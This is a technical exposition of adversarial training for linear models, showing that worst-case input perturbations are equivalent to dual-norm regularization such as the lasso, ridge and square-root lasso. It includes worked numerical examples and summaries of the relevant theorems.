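# Adversarial Training of Linear Models as Dual-Norm Regularization

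## Linear models, worst-case perturbations and dual norms

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs barely worsen its predictions. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the unmodified training data, whereas adversarial training minimizes it after an imagined adversary has changed every input, within a set budget, to make the loss as large as possible. Interest in the method comes mostly from neural networks. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, write that researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, well-chosen changes can make a deep network misclassify its input, first in image recognition and more recently in large language models.

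For a linear model, the adversary's problem has an exact, one-line solution that contains a norm of the model's weights. Statisticians have long used such norms as penalties to keep models from fitting noise, a technique called regularization. The norm that penalizes the weights is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbations, and the two are usually different. For example, defending against tiny changes to every feature leads to the same norm as the lasso, a standard method for selecting a few useful features from many.

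### The training problem

A linear model takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features, and computes the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. In regression, the target y is a number, w·x is the prediction, and the usual loss is the squared loss (y - w·x)². In classification, y is +1 or -1 and the sign of w·x is the predicted class. A common loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(-y(w·x))), which is close to zero when w·x has the correct sign and a large absolute value. Many models also add a constant to w·x, but it is omitted here because changing the input does not affect it.

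A budget for the adversary requires a way to measure the size of a change δ to the input. Three norms do most of the work in this field:

- The L1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single absolute change.

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms belong to the family of Lp norms, in which ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |δⱼ|^p, for p ≥ 1. A change of 0.1 to each of four features has L-infinity norm 0.1, L2 norm 0.2 and L1 norm 0.4. An L-infinity budget therefore lets the adversary change every feature by the full budget, while an L1 budget makes it divide that amount among the features.

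With a norm and a radius ε fixed, adversarial training chooses w to solve

minimize over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)).

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for the squared loss. Each of the n examples gets its own perturbation with a full budget, and the targets stay unchanged. As written, this is a min-max problem, with a maximization over the perturbations inside a minimization over the weights w. The worst perturbations depend on w, so all n must be recomputed whenever the weights change.

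### How far a perturbation can move the output

Linearity removes the input from the question at once, because w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ. The adversary can shift the output only by w·δ, and the possible shifts are the same for every example. The largest of them is a matter of definition. The dual norm of w is

‖w‖∗ = the largest value of w·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1,

and scaling v up by ε shows that the largest value of w·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖w‖∗. The smallest is -ε‖w‖∗, since reversing δ does not change its norm.

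*CPSC 540 Notes on Norms* (Schmidt, 2014) gives Hölder's inequality in the form Σⱼ|wⱼ||δⱼ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p‖w‖_q, which holds whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The case p = q = 2 is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and p = 1 pairs with q = ∞. Hence no Lp perturbation of size ε can change the output by more than ε‖w‖_q. Proving that this bound is exact, and that the Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm, requires finding a perturbation that reaches it.

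Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the adversary can change each feature by up to ε independently. To lower the output as much as possible, it moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. Coordinate j then contributes -ε|wⱼ|, and the total change is -ε‖w‖₁. Under an L2 budget, the best step is δ = -εw/‖w‖₂, which has length ε and changes the output by -ε(w·w)/‖w‖₂ = -ε‖w‖₂. Under an L1 budget, the absolute changes to the features can sum to at most ε, and changing feature j by one unit shifts the output by |wⱼ|. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the output by ε‖w‖∞. If several features tie for the largest absolute weight, any split among them works equally well. To raise the output instead, the adversary reverses the sign of each change.

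Take w = (3, -1, 0.5, 0) and ε = 0.1. The L1 norm of w is 4.5, the L2 norm is about 3.20 and the L-infinity norm is 3.

| Budget on the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Perturbation that lowers w·x most | Change in w·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | L1: 4.5 | (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0) | -0.45 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | L2: about 3.20 | about (-0.094, 0.031, -0.016, 0) | about -0.32 |
| L1, ε = 0.1 | L-infinity: 3 | (-0.1, 0, 0, 0) | -0.30 |

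The fourth feature has weight zero, so perturbing it does not change the model's output. Under the L-infinity budget, its entry in the perturbation can be anything from -0.1 to 0.1.

The order of the last column holds in general because the L-infinity norm of any vector is at most its L2 norm, which is at most its L1 norm. Every perturbation that fits an L1 budget of 0.1 therefore also fits an L2 budget of 0.1, and every one that fits the L2 budget fits an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Attacks with equal radii in different norms are not equally severe, so a comparison between norms has to include how the radii were set.

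With four features and one dominant weight the gap is modest, but it can be very large when a model has many small weights. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, each equal to 0.01 or -0.01. Its L2 norm is 1, its L1 norm is 100 and its L-infinity norm is 0.01. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε = 0.1 can therefore move the output by up to 10, compared with 0.1 for an L2 perturbation and 0.001 for an L1 perturbation of the same size. Lecture notes from MIT use the L-infinity case to illustrate that adversarial examples don't require a deep network, because the weights of a high-dimensional linear model usually have a large L1 norm, which lets changes too small to matter in any single feature add up to a large change in the output.

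### From the largest shift to the largest loss

The adversary wants a large loss, and a large shift in the output is only a means to it. For convex losses the two goals nearly coincide. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and the squared and logistic losses both have this property. Theorem 4 of Ribeiro and colleagues states that for any convex, lower-semicontinuous function L of the output,

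max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w·(x + δ)) = the larger of L(w·x + ε‖w‖∗) and L(w·x - ε‖w‖∗).

Lower semicontinuity is a mild condition that rules out certain jumps, and a convex function with finite values everywhere meets it automatically.

One way to see why the theorem is true is to shrink the perturbation that raises the output most to zero, then grow it in the opposite direction. As this happens, w·δ passes through every value from ε‖w‖∗ down to -ε‖w‖∗, so the outputs the adversary can reach fill an interval centred on w·x. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. The published proof instead writes the convex loss as the upper envelope of a family of straight lines. Against a line of slope u, the adversary gains exactly |u|ε‖w‖∗, and the proof then sorts the lines by the sign of their slope.

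For example, the four-weight model outputs w·x = 2 for the input x = (1, 1, 0, 5). If the target is 1.8, the squared loss is 0.04. By the theorem, an L-infinity adversary with ε = 0.1 can push the output as low as 1.55 or as high as 2.45, so we can find the worst-case loss without searching the four-dimensional set of perturbations. The squared errors at these two outputs are 0.0625 and 0.4225, so the worst-case loss is 0.4225, more than ten times the original.

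Usually the comparison is unnecessary because it is clear which end is worse. In regression, the adversary pushes the prediction further from the target on the side where it already lies, which adds ε‖w‖∗ to the absolute error. In classification, the adversary pushes the prediction toward the opposite label, which subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from the margin y(w·x). The theorem also covers a model that multiplies the input by a fixed matrix S and then applies weights w to Sx. The penalty then uses the dual norm of Sᵀw instead of w, because Sᵀw is the weight vector on the original input.

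This argument depends on the loss being convex. If the loss peaked between the two shifted outputs, the worst perturbation would use only enough of the budget to reach the peak. An appendix of the same paper contains such a case, where it extends the formula to principal component analysis, a method that summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most. The loss there is minus the square of a projection, which is concave, so the formula holds only while the budget is too small to bring the projection to zero. With a larger budget, the adversary does best by bringing the projection exactly to zero, which is inside the interval.

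### Why the problem becomes a convex minimization

Linear adversarial training is tractable partly because its objective is convex in w, a property that does not depend on the dual norm. For fixed perturbations, each example's loss is a convex function of a quantity that is linear in w, so the loss is convex in w. Taking the maximum over perturbations and averaging over examples both preserve convexity. Every local minimum is therefore global, so a training algorithm cannot get stuck in a suboptimal one. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, a 2026 analysis of gradient descent on the L-infinity version of logistic regression, relies on this convexity in its proofs.

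The other fact is the theorem above, which uses the dual norm to express the inner maximum in closed form. A maximum over infinitely many perturbations might be convex and still be hard to evaluate, but with the closed form only an ordinary minimization over w remains. No comparable formula is available for neural networks in general. They are trained by alternating between searching for an attack and adjusting the weights against the attack found. Bungert and Schmitt point out that this common practice lacks a firm justification, because the maximum destroys differentiability and the classical theorem that would justify taking the gradient at the worst perturbation requires that perturbation to be unique.

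The L1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero, which is also where the L-infinity adversary can't change the prediction by perturbing that feature. These kinks can make the training problem slow to solve even though it is convex. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, used whole-genome data on 504 wheat lines to predict a trait. A general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day, while their own solver, which replaces the problem with a sequence of reweighted least-squares problems, finished in under five minutes.

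For classification, they replace the norm with an extra variable and move the norm's kink into a constraint, which leaves a smooth function to minimize. The bound on the error after k steps then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. The standard method from deep learning also finds the exact worst perturbation when the model is linear, but its error bound shrinks only as 1/√k. Reducing that bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many at the 1/k rate.

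### Lasso and ridge regression

The two classical penalties for least squares correspond to two of these norms. Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₂², where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the weights and makes them vary less from one sample to the next, but it almost never sets a weight to exactly zero.

The lasso minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₁. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced it in an equivalent form that caps the sum of the absolute weights. He wanted to combine the stability of ridge regression with a model small enough to interpret. On a prostate cancer dataset with eight candidate predictors, the lasso gave nonzero weights to three.

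Tibshirani explains the zeros with a picture of a model with two weights, one on each axis. Ellipses surround the least-squares solution, each joining pairs of weights with the same squared error, and larger ellipses have larger errors. The cap on the L1 norm confines the weights to a square with its corners on the axes. The lasso solution is the point where the smallest ellipse to reach the square touches it. This point is often a corner, where one of the weights is zero. The corresponding region for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners.

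When the features are orthogonal and have equal length, the lasso moves every least-squares weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, while ridge regression multiplies every weight by the same factor. If the least-squares weights are 3 and 0.4, a lasso shift of 0.5 gives 2.5 and 0, and a ridge factor of one half gives 1.5 and 0.2. The L1 penalty grows by λ per unit of weight even near zero, so the lasso sets a feature's weight to zero if the feature would reduce the error by less than λ per unit of weight. The squared penalty grows very slowly near zero, so ridge regression shrinks small weights without removing them.

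An L-infinity adversary introduces the same L1 norm as the lasso, but the lasso adds its penalty once, to the average loss, whereas the adversary's ε‖w‖₁ enters inside the loss of every example. How much this difference matters depends on how the adversary may divide its budget among the examples, as *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows for the squared loss. If every example has its own cap of ε, the result is adversarial training. If instead only the root mean square of the individual budgets must stay below ε, the adversary perturbs each example in proportion to the size of its error, and the worst-case average loss is (RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. The norm is now outside the sum over examples, and for L-infinity perturbations the minimizer is that of the square-root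 lasso, which uses the root of the average squared error in place of the average itself.

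## Robust regression with bounded error in each feature: the lasso

An older derivation of the square-root lasso starts from measurement error instead of an attack on a trained model. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) suppose that the recorded value of every feature may be wrong, and that only the size of the errors is known. They use robust regression, which looks for the weights that give the smallest residual under the worst errors of that size.

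The training inputs are the rows of an n × d matrix X, so column xⱼ holds the values of feature j across all n examples. The vector y holds the targets, and r = y - Xw is the vector of residuals for weights w. The adversary adds an error matrix E with columns e₁, …, e_d to X. It can choose any E in the uncertainty set, which here contains every matrix whose columns all have L2 norm at most c. The adversary can put all of a column's error on one example or spread it over all n, and the error in one column does not affect the limit on any other.

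The bound c applies to a whole column, so it depends on the number of examples. If each recorded value of a feature is off by 0.1, the error in a column of 100 values has L2 norm 1.

### The worst errors

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every w,

max over E of ‖y - (X + E)w‖₂ = ‖y - Xw‖₂ + c‖w‖₁.

If each feature has its own bound cⱼ, the last term becomes the weighted sum Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|, which penalizes wⱼ more heavily when feature j can have a larger error.

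The first half of the proof bounds the residual norm from above. The errors change the residual vector from r to r - Ew, where Ew = w₁e₁ + … + w_d e_d. By the triangle inequality, the norm of r - Ew is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ|wⱼ|‖eⱼ‖₂. Each ‖eⱼ‖₂ is at most c, so the residual norm is at most ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁ for every allowed error.

For the other half, we construct an error that reaches this bound. Let u = r/‖r‖₂ be the unit vector in the direction of the residuals, or any unit vector if r is zero. Set eⱼ = -c·sign(wⱼ)u. Each column has length at most c, so the error is allowed. Column j adds -wⱼeⱼ = c|wⱼ|u to the residual vector. Since r = ‖r‖₂u, the new residual vector is (‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁)u.

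Suppose there are three examples and two features, with columns x₁ = (1, 0, 2) and x₂ = (1, 1, 0), targets y = (3, -2, 6) and weights w = (2, -1). The predictions are (1, -1, 4), so the residuals are (2, -1, 2), with Euclidean norm 3. The ℓ₁ norm of w is also 3, so with c = 0.3 the worst-case residual norm is 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.9.

The unit vector u is (2/3, -1/3, 2/3), so the worst errors are e₁ = (-0.2, 0.1, -0.2) and e₂ = (0.2, -0.1, 0.2). The altered columns are (0.8, 0.1, 1.8) and (1.2, 0.9, 0.2), the predictions become (0.4, -0.7, 3.4), and the residuals become (2.6, -1.3, 2.6). The norm of the residuals is √15.21 = 3.9, which matches the formula. Errors that moved the residual vector the same distance at right angles to r would have raised the norm only to about 3.13.

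The worst-case perturbation changes every feature of example i by c|uᵢ|, which is proportional to the size of that example's residual. The L-infinity adversary with a root-mean-square budget ε, from the end of the previous section, makes the same changes. Its worst-case root-mean-square error is RMSE + ε‖w‖₁, and multiplying this by √n gives the formula of Theorem 1 with c = √n·ε.

Xu and colleagues also suggest how to choose the bounds. If the distribution of the measurement errors is known, one can sample from it and set cⱼ so that a column's error exceeds it with a small, chosen probability. If only the mean and the second moments are known, a convex program bounds that probability.

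### How the square-root lasso matches the lasso

Choosing w to minimize the worst case means minimizing ‖y - Xw‖₂ + c‖w‖₁. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010) named this problem in *Square-Root Lasso*. The ordinary lasso squares the residual norm and divides it by n before adding λ‖w‖₁. Xu and colleagues remark that the two versions "coincide up to a change of the regularization coefficient", and the conditions for a minimum show how the two coefficients are related.

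At a minimum of the square-root lasso with nonzero residuals, every feature with a nonzero weight satisfies xⱼ·r/‖r‖₂ = c·sign(wⱼ), and every feature with zero weight satisfies |xⱼ·r|/‖r‖₂ ≤ c. The lasso's conditions have the same form, with (2/n)xⱼ·r on the left and λ in place of c. A solution ŵ of the square-root lasso with residuals r̂ therefore also solves the lasso with

λ = 2c‖r̂‖₂/n.

The conversion also works in the other direction, so the two methods produce the same solutions as c and λ vary, except when some weights fit the training data perfectly. In that case, the square-root lasso chooses such weights at small positive values of c, whereas the lasso generally approaches them only as λ goes to zero.

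Take two examples and one feature, with x₁ = (1, 0) and y = (5, 4). The square-root lasso with c = 0.6 gives the weight 2, which leaves residuals (3, 4) with norm 5. The formula gives λ = 2 × 0.6 × 5/2 = 3, and the lasso with λ = 3 also gives the weight 2.

The conversion depends on the residuals, so a fixed c does not correspond to a fixed λ across datasets. Suppose we measure the targets in smaller units, so that y becomes (10, 8). The square-root lasso with c = 0.6 gives the weight 4, which is the old weight expressed in the new units. The lasso with λ = 3 gives 7, and we must raise λ to 6 to get 4. For the same reason, the right λ for the lasso depends on how noisy the targets are, which is usually unknown. The square-root lasso can be tuned without knowing or estimating the noise level. Belloni and colleagues prove that it still achieves the error rate of a lasso tuned with the true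 level, and their proof does not assume Gaussian noise.

### Other bounds and other penalties

Column-wise bounds are pessimistic because they allow every feature to have its largest error at the same time. Corollary 1 of Xu and colleagues instead limits the column errors jointly. Let cⱼ be the norm of the error in column j, and require the vector (c₁, …, c_d) to have norm at most c. For fixed cⱼ, the argument above gives a worst case of ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|. By the definition of the dual norm, maximizing the sum over the allowed cⱼ gives c‖w‖∗. The corollary applies when the norm on (c₁, …, c_d) is unaffected by reordering the entries or changing their signs, as is true of all the Lp norms. The residual norm can be any norm, provided that the same norm measures the column errors.

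Taking the L2 norm of the column amounts bounds the Frobenius norm of E, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and gives the penalty c‖w‖₂. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, had studied this kind of uncertainty a decade earlier, with errors in the targets as well as the features. They computed the solution with about as much computation as one singular value decomposition and interpreted it as a form of Tikhonov (ridge) regularization, in which the size of the data errors determines the strength of the penalty. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, also solved a regression problem with explicit bounds on the data errors.

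An error in the targets acts like an error in an extra column whose weight is fixed at -1. If a single Frobenius-norm bound c covers the errors in both X and y, the penalty becomes c√(1 + ‖w‖₂²).

Unlike the ridge penalty, c‖w‖₂ is not squared. The two methods again share a family of solutions, with λ = c‖r̂‖₂/(n‖ŵ‖₂) as long as neither norm is zero. The unsquared norm is not differentiable at w = 0, so a large enough c sets all the weights to exactly zero. With a smaller c, the penalty rarely removes a feature, as in ridge regression.

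An adversary might corrupt only a few features. Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017), in *The Trimmed Lasso*, consider errors in at most k columns, where the error in each column has norm at most c. The adversary attacks the k features with the largest absolute weights, so the penalty is c times the sum of those k absolute weights. Setting k = d recovers the lasso penalty.

The table applies these bounds to the weights w = (2, -1) from the three-example dataset, with c = 0.3.

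| Bound on the errors | Increase in the residual norm | For w = (2, -1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each column has L2 norm at most c | c‖w‖₁ | 0.90 |
| The same, but at most one column is wrong | c‖w‖∞ | 0.60 |
| The whole matrix has Frobenius norm at most c | c‖w‖₂ | 0.67 |
| The column norms sum to at most c | c‖w‖∞ | 0.60 |

All of these penalties come from assuming worst-case errors. Total least squares, a classical method for noisy features, instead corrects the data in whatever way most improves the fit. Bertsimas and colleagues show that with errors in at most k columns, this optimistic approach leads to a penalty on all the weights except the k largest, plus another regularization term. The same assumption about which errors are possible can therefore lead to a penalty on either the largest or the smallest weights, depending on whether we guard against the errors or try to correct them.

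### Why some weights become zero

The lasso's zero weights are usually explained by comparing how much a feature improves the fit with how much its weight adds to the penalty. Xu and colleagues instead explain that a feature gets zero weight if an allowed error could make it irrelevant.

Their Theorem 5 makes this precise. Let I be a set of features to keep, and suppose we alter the other columns by an allowed error and then hold them fixed, so that only the columns in I remain uncertain. If this new robust problem has a solution that uses only features in I, then so does the original problem.

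To see why, let ŵ be that solution. It gives the altered columns zero weight, so errors in them cannot affect its residuals, and its worst case is the same in both problems. Any other weights have a worst case at least as bad in the original problem as in the new one, because the original adversary could make the same alteration and then attack the columns in I. So ŵ is also optimal in the original problem. The proof uses no special property of the L2 norm, so it works for other residual norms.

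With the L2 norm, a feature is irrelevant if its column is orthogonal to the targets and to every feature in I, because adding a multiple of it to the predictions only lengthens the residual vector. An error can make a column orthogonal to these vectors by removing its projection onto their span. Theorem 6 uses this to show that features outside I get zero weight if their projections are all shorter than c. If a projection has length exactly c, a solution with zero weight still exists, but there may be others.

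In the example with x₁ = (1, 0) and y = (5, 4), the projection of x₁ onto y has length 5/√41, or about 0.78. With an error bound of 0.6, the adversary cannot remove this projection, and the feature gets weight 2. With a bound of 0.8, the adversary can change the column to about (0.39, -0.49), which is at right angles to y, and the feature gets zero weight.

For the L2 norm, the converse of Theorem 5 also holds when the residuals are nonzero. A feature with zero weight satisfies |xⱼ·r|/‖r‖₂ ≤ c, where the left side is the length of the column's projection onto the residuals. The adversary can therefore remove that projection, and the altered feature cannot reduce the remaining error. The robustness explanation and the usual one thus describe the same condition for a zero weight. The robustness argument also gives the threshold c a physical meaning, and its proof carries over to other losses.

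It also explains why the Frobenius bound does not select features. Under that bound, the adversary divides its budget in proportion to the absolute weights, so a feature with a tiny weight gets only a tiny error. If other weights are nonzero, raising a weight from zero to a small value t adds only about ct²/(2‖w‖₂) to the penalty. Under column-wise bounds, the feature gets an error of size c however small its weight, so the penalty rises by ct.

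In the conference version of the paper, Xu and colleagues further show that a feature always gets zero weight if its column is shorter than its error bound, because an error could then erase the column. They also show that with n examples and more than n features, some optimal solution has at most n nonzero weights.

### Sparsity and stability

Although the lasso protects against errors in the data, its solution can change a great deal when the data change slightly. Robustness in the sense of Theorem 1 concerns the residuals of a fixed w when the data are wrong, whereas algorithmic stability concerns how much the fitted model changes when one training example is removed. Xu and colleagues use uniform stability, which measures the largest resulting change in the loss over all training sets and test points. For ridge regression, this change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but their Theorem 9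 shows that for the lasso it need not shrink at all.

The proof uses a dataset in which every feature appears twice. If w is an optimal set of weights for a single copy, the lasso can put w on the first copies and zero on the second, or the reverse, with the same objective value. We then add one example with target zero, whose first copies are all zero and whose second copies form a vector z. Putting w on the first copies predicts this example perfectly, so it is optimal for the enlarged dataset. Without this example, putting w on the second copies is also optimal, but it predicts w·z for the example instead of zero. Choosing the data and z to make this error as large as possible gives a bound that does not improve with more examples.

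This worst case requires exact duplicates, an example in which the duplicates disagree, and an algorithm that breaks the tie in the least favourable way. Near-duplicates cause a milder form of the problem in practice. When several features are noisy copies of the same hidden variable, the lasso tends to select one of them, and which one it selects varies from sample to sample.

In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) extend the result beyond the lasso and conclude that sparsity and uniform stability are incompatible. Other notions of stability are less demanding. In *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, Smith and Thakurta (2013) give conditions on the data under which the lasso is robust to small changes.

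Proofs that a method will predict well on new data often rely on its stability, but the lasso is not stable, so Xu and colleagues use its robustness instead. They show that the worst-case training error is at least as large as the error on a smoothed version of the data, in which each training point is spread evenly over a small cube. As the number of examples grows and the cube shrinks slowly enough, the smoothed data approach the true distribution, so the lasso's prediction error approaches that of the best linear model.

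The result was already known, and this proof needs a lot of data when there are many features. It requires n·a^(d+1) to grow without limit, where a = c/√n is half the width of the cube. With ten features, if a is halved, keeping this quantity constant takes 2,048 times as many examples.

### When the penalty is exact

For any bounded set of error matrices E, the worst-case residual norm is at most the ordinary residual norm plus h(w), where h(w) is the largest norm of Ew over the set. This follows from the triangle inequality. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, determine when this bound is exact for every w and every vector of residuals. In those cases, minimizing the worst-case residual norm is the same problem as minimizing the ordinary residual norm with h(w) as a penalty.

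With the L2 norm, the bound is exact for a given r and w if one of the largest possible shifts Ew points directly opposite to r, because subtracting it then lengthens r as much as possible. Under column-wise bounds, the possible shifts fill a ball of radius c‖w‖₁, which extends equally far in every direction, so such a shift always exists. The same holds under Frobenius bounds, where the ball has radius c‖w‖₂.

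Suppose instead that each entry of X may be wrong by up to c. Each residual can then shift by up to c‖w‖₁ independently of the others, so the possible shifts fill a cube. The longest shifts point to the corners and have length √n·c‖w‖₁, but the residual vector rarely points toward a corner, so its norm usually grows by less. The largest possible norm is that of the vector with entries |rᵢ| + c‖w‖₁, which depends on how the residuals are distributed among the examples.

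If w = (2, -1) again and each entry can be wrong by up to 0.1, each residual can grow by 0.3. The three residual vectors below all have norm 3.

| Residuals | Worst-case norm | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| (2, -1, 2) | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| (√3, √3, √3) | 3.52 | 0.52 |

A penalty that depends only on w would add the same amount in every row, so it can't reproduce the worst case. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the increase always lies between c‖w‖₁ and √n·c‖w‖₁. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit is 100 times the lower, so the size of the errors no longer determines how strong the penalty should be.

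Their general result covers residuals measured in the Lp norm and errors bounded in the Lq norm taken over all the matrix entries. With at least two examples, the penalty is exact only if p is 1, q or infinity. For any other p and any nonzero w, the worst case is strictly below the upper bound for almost every residual vector.

One of the paper's examples conflicts with this rule. It derives the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, from an entry-wise bound plus a Frobenius bound, with residuals measured in the L2 norm, but the entry-wise bound does not produce an exact L1 penalty under that norm. Using a column-wise bound instead fixes the derivation, because both kinds of error can then lengthen the residual vector in its own direction.

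Whether the penalty is exact depends on the loss as well as the errors. If we measure the residuals by the sum of their absolute values, the entry-wise adversary adds exactly c‖w‖₁ to each of the n terms, so the penalty nc‖w‖₁ is exact. If we instead minimize the largest absolute residual, the penalty c‖w‖₁ is exact. Bertsimas and Copenhaver find that whenever each row of X has its own error bound, as in adversarial training, the penalty is exact for these two losses but not for least squares.

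## Least squares when every example is attacked separately

When every example has its own budget, the worst-case squared loss has a simple formula, but no penalty on the weights alone reproduces it. The formula multiplies the norm of the weights by the size of the residuals, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves, and a model with enough features fits its training data exactly when the attack radius is small.

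### The three terms of the objective

In regression, the adversary adds ε‖w‖∗ to the absolute error on every example. With residuals rᵢ = yᵢ - w·xᵢ, adversarial training therefore minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗)².

This is Proposition 1 of Ribeiro and colleagues. Expanding the square gives

MSE + 2ε‖w‖∗·MAE + ε²‖w‖∗²,

where MSE is the mean squared residual and MAE is the mean absolute residual. The first term is the ordinary least-squares objective and the last is a squared penalty. The cross term in the middle multiplies the dual norm by the mean absolute residual.

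With weights w = (2, -1), the three-example dataset from the previous section has residuals (2, -1, 2), an MSE of 3 and an MAE of 5/3. Under L-infinity perturbations with ε = 0.1, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.3, so the three terms are 3, 1 and 0.09, and the worst-case loss is 4.09. Adding 0.3 to each absolute residual and averaging the squares gives the same number.

If the examples shared one root-mean-square budget of 0.1, the cross term would contain the RMSE instead of the MAE, and the worst-case loss would be about 4.13. The MAE never exceeds the RMSE, and equals it only when all residuals have the same absolute value.

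The table compares how much the objective grows, per unit, when the norm of the weights increases slightly and the residuals stay the same.

| Method | Objective | Cost per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | MSE + λ‖w‖₁ | λ |
| Ridge regression | MSE + λ‖w‖₂² | 2λ‖w‖₂ |
| One budget shared by all examples | (RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)² | 2ε(RMSE + ε‖w‖∗) |
| A separate budget for each example | MSE + 2ε‖w‖∗·MAE + ε²‖w‖∗² | 2ε(MAE + ε‖w‖∗) |

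In the three-example dataset, the penalty with separate budgets is about 0.39 per unit of norm. If the residuals were ten times smaller and the norm stayed the same, it would be about 0.09, and with a perfect fit it would be 0.06. The lasso penalty is λ per unit of norm in all three cases.

The cross term also penalizes small residuals much more than squared error does. A residual of 0.01 contributes only 0.0001 to the squared error before averaging, but with ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 the cross term adds 0.006, sixty times as much. Adversarial training therefore sets some residuals to exactly zero, for the same reason that an L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero.

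### When the solution matches the lasso or ridge regression

Under L2 perturbations, adversarial training can give weights that no ridge penalty produces, even though the dual norm is also the L2 norm. Let a dataset have two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 3 and 1. Ridge regression shrinks both least-squares weights by the same factor, so the first weight is three times the second whatever the penalty. Adversarial training with ε = 0.6 gives approximately (2.56, 1, 0), which misses the first target by 0.44 and fits the second exactly.

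The conditions for a minimum show where the difference comes from. If no residual is zero, the adversarially trained weights satisfy

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + ε‖w‖∗·(1/n) Σᵢ sign(rᵢ)xᵢ = ε(MAE + ε‖w‖∗)g,

where g is a gradient of the dual norm at w, or a subgradient if the norm has a kink there. For the lasso and ridge regression, the left side contains only the first sum. The second sum is zero if the inputs of the examples that the model predicts too low add up to the same vector as the inputs of those it predicts too high. In that case, the weights ŵ from L-infinity training also solve the lasso with

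λ = 2ε(MAE + ε‖ŵ‖₁),

and nonzero weights from L2 training also solve ridge regression with

λ = ε² + ε·MAE/‖ŵ‖₂.

Both values of λ depend on the solution, so we cannot convert ε to λ before fitting the model.

Proposition 4 of Ribeiro and colleagues gives conditions that are easier to check:

- No target is negative.
- Every feature has mean zero over the training data.
- The dual norm of the solution is at most the smallest value of yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖.

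The last condition implies that |w·xᵢ| ≤ ‖w‖∗‖xᵢ‖ ≤ yᵢ, so no prediction exceeds its target and no residual is negative. The mean absolute residual therefore equals the mean residual. Since the features have mean zero, the predictions do too, and the mean residual equals the mean target ȳ. The cross term becomes 2εȳ‖w‖∗, so the whole penalty depends only on ‖w‖∗ and increases with it. Some λ therefore gives the same solution in the lasso or ridge regression.

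These conditions are restrictive. The bound on the norm usually requires a fairly large radius, and some targets become negative when their mean is subtracted, as is common before fitting a model without a constant. Yet L-infinity training and the lasso give very similar weights on a diabetes dataset, discussed in the next section, even where the conditions fail.

To explain this, Ribeiro and colleagues consider features whose distribution is symmetric around zero. Multiplying such an input by a random sign does not change its distribution, so the average of sign(rᵢ)xᵢ should approach zero as the number of examples grows. The argument treats the signs as independent of the inputs, but when the penalty shrinks the weights, the residuals still contain part of the signal, so their signs correlate with the features.

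When the features are Gaussian and the noise is independent, the similarity has another explanation that allows for this correlation. In a large sample, the average of sign(rᵢ)xᵢ is a positive multiple of the average of rᵢxᵢ, so the second sum only rescales the first. Adversarial training therefore has approximately the same solution as the lasso or ridge regression with a suitable λ.

### The radius that sets every weight to zero

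With a large enough budget, the adversary makes the features useless. Proposition 3 of Ribeiro and colleagues states that w = 0 minimizes the objective if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁,

where ‖·‖ is the norm that limits the perturbations. Entry j of Xᵀy is xⱼ·y, the inner product of feature j with the targets.

To derive the threshold, we check when the adversary can make all of these inner products zero. Perturbing each input by δᵢ changes Xᵀy by Σᵢ yᵢδᵢ, which has norm at most ε‖y‖₁. The adversary can cancel Xᵀy by choosing δᵢ = -sign(yᵢ)Xᵀy/‖y‖₁. Each of these perturbations has norm ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, so the adversary can use them exactly when ε is at least the threshold. Zero weights then minimize the squared error on the perturbed data. Since perturbing the inputs does not change the predictions of a zero-weight model, no other weights can have a smaller worst-case loss.

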